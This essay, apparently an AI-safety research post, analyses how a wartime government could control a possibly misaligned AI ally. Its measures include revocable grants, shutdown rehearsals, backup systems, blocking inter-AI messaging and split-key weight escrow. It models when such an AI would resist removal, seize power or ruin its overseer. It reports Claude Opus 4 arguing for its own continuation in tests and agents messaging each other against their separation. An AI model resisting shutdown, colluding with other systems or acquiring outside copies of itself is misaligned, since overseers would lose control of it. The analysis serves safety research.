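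Two systems with the same weights are poor substitutes for each other, since a flaw in one is probably a flaw in both. Two different systems might make a deal with each other, so North should also keep them from exchanging messages. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be separate.

North can also limit its ally's authority by task and date. If the order reads "food and fuel convoys in the eastern region until 30 June", a depot commander can see on 1 July that the authority has ended, without waiting for news from the capital. North should also forbid the ally to sign contracts that outlast that authority. This would raise North's fuel costs, because suppliers usually charge more for short contracts.

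Narrow orders tend to widen in a war. When the front moves, a commander in the east will need trucks from the west, and somebody will waive the limit. After repeated waivers, few people will remember the original limit.

Finally, North can rehearse the removal. Suppose it runs one of ten regions without the ally for one day a month, using human planners and the second system, and they deliver 70% of the usual load. North loses about 0.1% of the month's deliveries, but its planners stay in practice and it learns which depots can't manage without the ally. Commanders may postpone the rehearsals in the worst months, which may be when the ally is becoming hardest to replace.

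Rehearsals could also calm the ally, since it has little reason to resist a shutdown that always ends the next morning. North might then be tempted to disguise the real removal as a rehearsal. That might work once, but it would give later AI systems that heard about it reason to resist every rehearsal. It would also be the kind of lie that Redwood Research's honesty policies are meant to prevent.

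### Why an easily revoked grant is a poor reward

All of these designs make the grants safer for North but less valuable to an ally that expects to lose them.

Suppose keeping a grant after the war is worth 20 units to the ally, the same as the reward North promised earlier. If North were certain to leave the grant alone, it would again be worth 16 units on average, while helping uses 6 units of machine time. Let *r* be the chance, in the ally's view, that North will try to revoke the grant, and *s* the chance that the attempt would succeed. Ignoring any damage from the attempt itself, the grant is worth 16(1 − *rs*) units to the ally, which is at least 6 only if *rs* is at most 0.625.

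An ally that thinks there is a 50% chance North will try to revoke its grants will therefore help even if revocation is certain to work, because *rs* is then 0.5. If it puts *r* at 0.8, it will help only if *s* is below about 0.78. If it is sure that North will try, it will help only if *s* is below 0.625.

But *r* depends on *s*, because North is more likely to try when it expects to succeed. On the earlier figures, where recovering the grants is worth 20 to North and a failed attempt loses 200, trying is worthwhile only if *s* is above 91%. If *s* is lower, a North that looks only at its own payoff will leave the grant alone, and the ally can count on the full 16 units. If *s* is higher, North will try, and the grant is worth less than 1.5 units to the ally, so in this model North can't reward its ally with anything it could safely take back.

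Reducing the loss from a failed revocation doesn't help. If rehearsals and a second system cut that loss to 20 units, North would gain by trying whenever its chance of success was above 50%, so the ally would value a hard-to-revoke grant less than before.

The model leaves out North's reputation, conscience and courts, any of which might lower *r*. It also assumes that the ally wants to keep the grant after the war. An ally that needs the compute only for an 18-month calculation loses nothing when the 24-month lease ends.

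Much of the difficulty comes from using the same grants as both tools and rewards. The ally needs compute and logins to do its work, but it can work just as well if they expire every month. North could reward it with something else that is safe to give even though North can't take it back.

### What could North safely give away for good?

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they give it. Payments that give the AI a lot of freedom and influence, such as a copy of its weights on outside hardware, are the most likely to help it seize power. Payments that bring little influence are safer, but they appeal mainly to AIs with short-term wants.

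Putting the ally's money in trust is a compromise. The ally can gain lasting influence through a cause it supports, while the trustees can refuse to spend the money on anything harmful. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law could confiscate the assets of a company run by misaligned AIs, and that without such companies these AIs would gather resources less visibly. North therefore has good reason to let its ally own a registered company, but the risk of confiscation also gives the ally good reason to want its reward, including any trust, kept outside North.

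Another option is a promise never to delete the ally. There is one existing example, though it was not made in wartime or as part of a bargain. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but didn't promise to act on them.

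Anthropic made its model deprecation commitments partly for safety reasons. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It preferred ethical means but sometimes misbehaved when the test left it none. In a trial of the retirement interviews, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to particular models, and Anthropic did some of both. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

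Unlike a promise of 20 units, this promise would take few resources to keep. North's ally would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and deleting it would save North almost nothing, so the ally has some reason to expect North to keep its word. North's main reason to break the promise would be fear that somebody might steal the file and run it.

The promise of preservation has two weaknesses as a reward. First, Anthropic preserves its models whether or not they cooperate, so the promise gives them no reason to. The taxonomy makes a similar point that if it would be wrong to deny easily satisfied AIs what they want, offering it gives little bargaining power. North would have to make preservation conditional, which means being willing to delete an ally that refused to help. Second, an ally with plans for the world might care little about being kept in storage. Sonnet 3.6's neutral answers suggest that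 some models care little either way, though one interview can't show how a misaligned system would act.

A promise by North also lasts only as long as North does. North could instead encrypt the weights, give a copy to each of five foreign institutions, and divide the key so that any three of them must cooperate to decrypt it. If each has a 90% chance of keeping its copy and its part of the key safe for 20 years, the chance that at least three succeed is about 99%. If each has a 5% chance of giving its part to somebody who wants to run the model, the chance that three or more do so is only about 0.1%. These figures assume that the five act independently, but a war or a wave of bribery could affect several at once.

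### North's three grants, redesigned

Suppose North rewrites the original bargain along these lines. The estimates of lost speed are invented.

| Original grant | Redesigned grant | Cost in North's chance of winning | Effect on the ally's willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute lease | Seven-day leases, which two officials renew | 1 point, from mistaken lapses | The lease is no longer a reward |
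| Authority over all logistics | Authority by region for 30 days, a second system with a tenth of the convoys, monthly rehearsals | 3 points, from delays and waivers | Small, unless the ally wanted to make itself hard to remove |
| Copy of the weights on outside hardware | Encrypted copies with five institutions, and money in a neutral bank | None | Enough for an ally that wants fair compensation, too little for one that wants to act on its own |

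North's chance of winning falls from 80% to 76%. The deposit alone has to cover the ally's 6 units, since the ally may place no value on preservation. If the ally again thinks the bank is 90% likely to pay, North must deposit about 8.8 units instead of 8.3, which still costs it about 6.7 on average. If three of the institutions leaked their parts of the key and the model later ruined North, the loss would be 300 units, but a 0.1% chance of this adds only about 0.3 to North's average cost. North ends up about 19 units better off than if it fought alone.

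Under the original bargain, with 6 units of concessions in advance, North gained 24 minus the expected loss from the outside copy, or 15 if the chance of ruin was 3%. North does better under the redesign if it thinks that chance is above about 1.7%.

But the ally might refuse the new terms. If North would gain 15 from the original bargain, it should insist on the redesign only when it thinks the chance of refusal is below about 21%. An ally with a competing offer from South is more likely to refuse.

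### A faction that is about to lose

A government may keep its safeguards in an even war but give its ally whatever it asks for when defeat is likely. Suppose North's ministers consider ruin by their ally no worse than defeat by South, and estimate a 6% chance that an outside copy would ruin a victorious North. In the even war, handing over the copy and dropping the other safeguards gives them an 80% chance of victory, and about a 75% chance of winning and avoiding ruin. The redesign gives them 76%, so they keep the safeguards. If the ally could only raise their chance of victory from 20% to 50%, those figures would be 47% and 46%, and they would drop the safeguards.

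One option is to agree before the war on safeguards that are hard to drop during it. If every chip licence needs signatures from three of five parties, some of them foreign, a frightened cabinet can't issue one alone. Petrie mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as possible authorisers. But governments may not buy chips that foreigners can switch off, and a government that holds the chips could try to bypass the licensing. In a civil war, the side in power might control all the signing keys. Its opponents would then look for unlicensed chips, and an AI ally would be useful for finding them.

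North and South could also agree to limit what they grant. If both give their AI allies copies of the allies' own weights, neither side improves its odds and both take on the danger. A shared ban would also prevent an ally from using one side's offer to get a better one from the other.

Restraint near defeat has some precedent. Germany did not use its large stocks of nerve agents on the battlefield as it collapsed in 1945, although it had murdered millions of people with poison gas in its camps. Historians usually give fear of retaliation as one reason. Japan did use gas against China, which could not retaliate with gas.

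Retaliation would be a weaker deterrent here than it is against gas attacks, which everyone notices. A file can cross a border without anybody knowing, and North could not punish South for a breach it had not seen. The two sides would do better to limit things they can inspect, such as the number and location of large chip clusters outside their own data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists several ways for chips to report their location, but most would need new hardware, and a side that was already losing would have little reason to wait for it.
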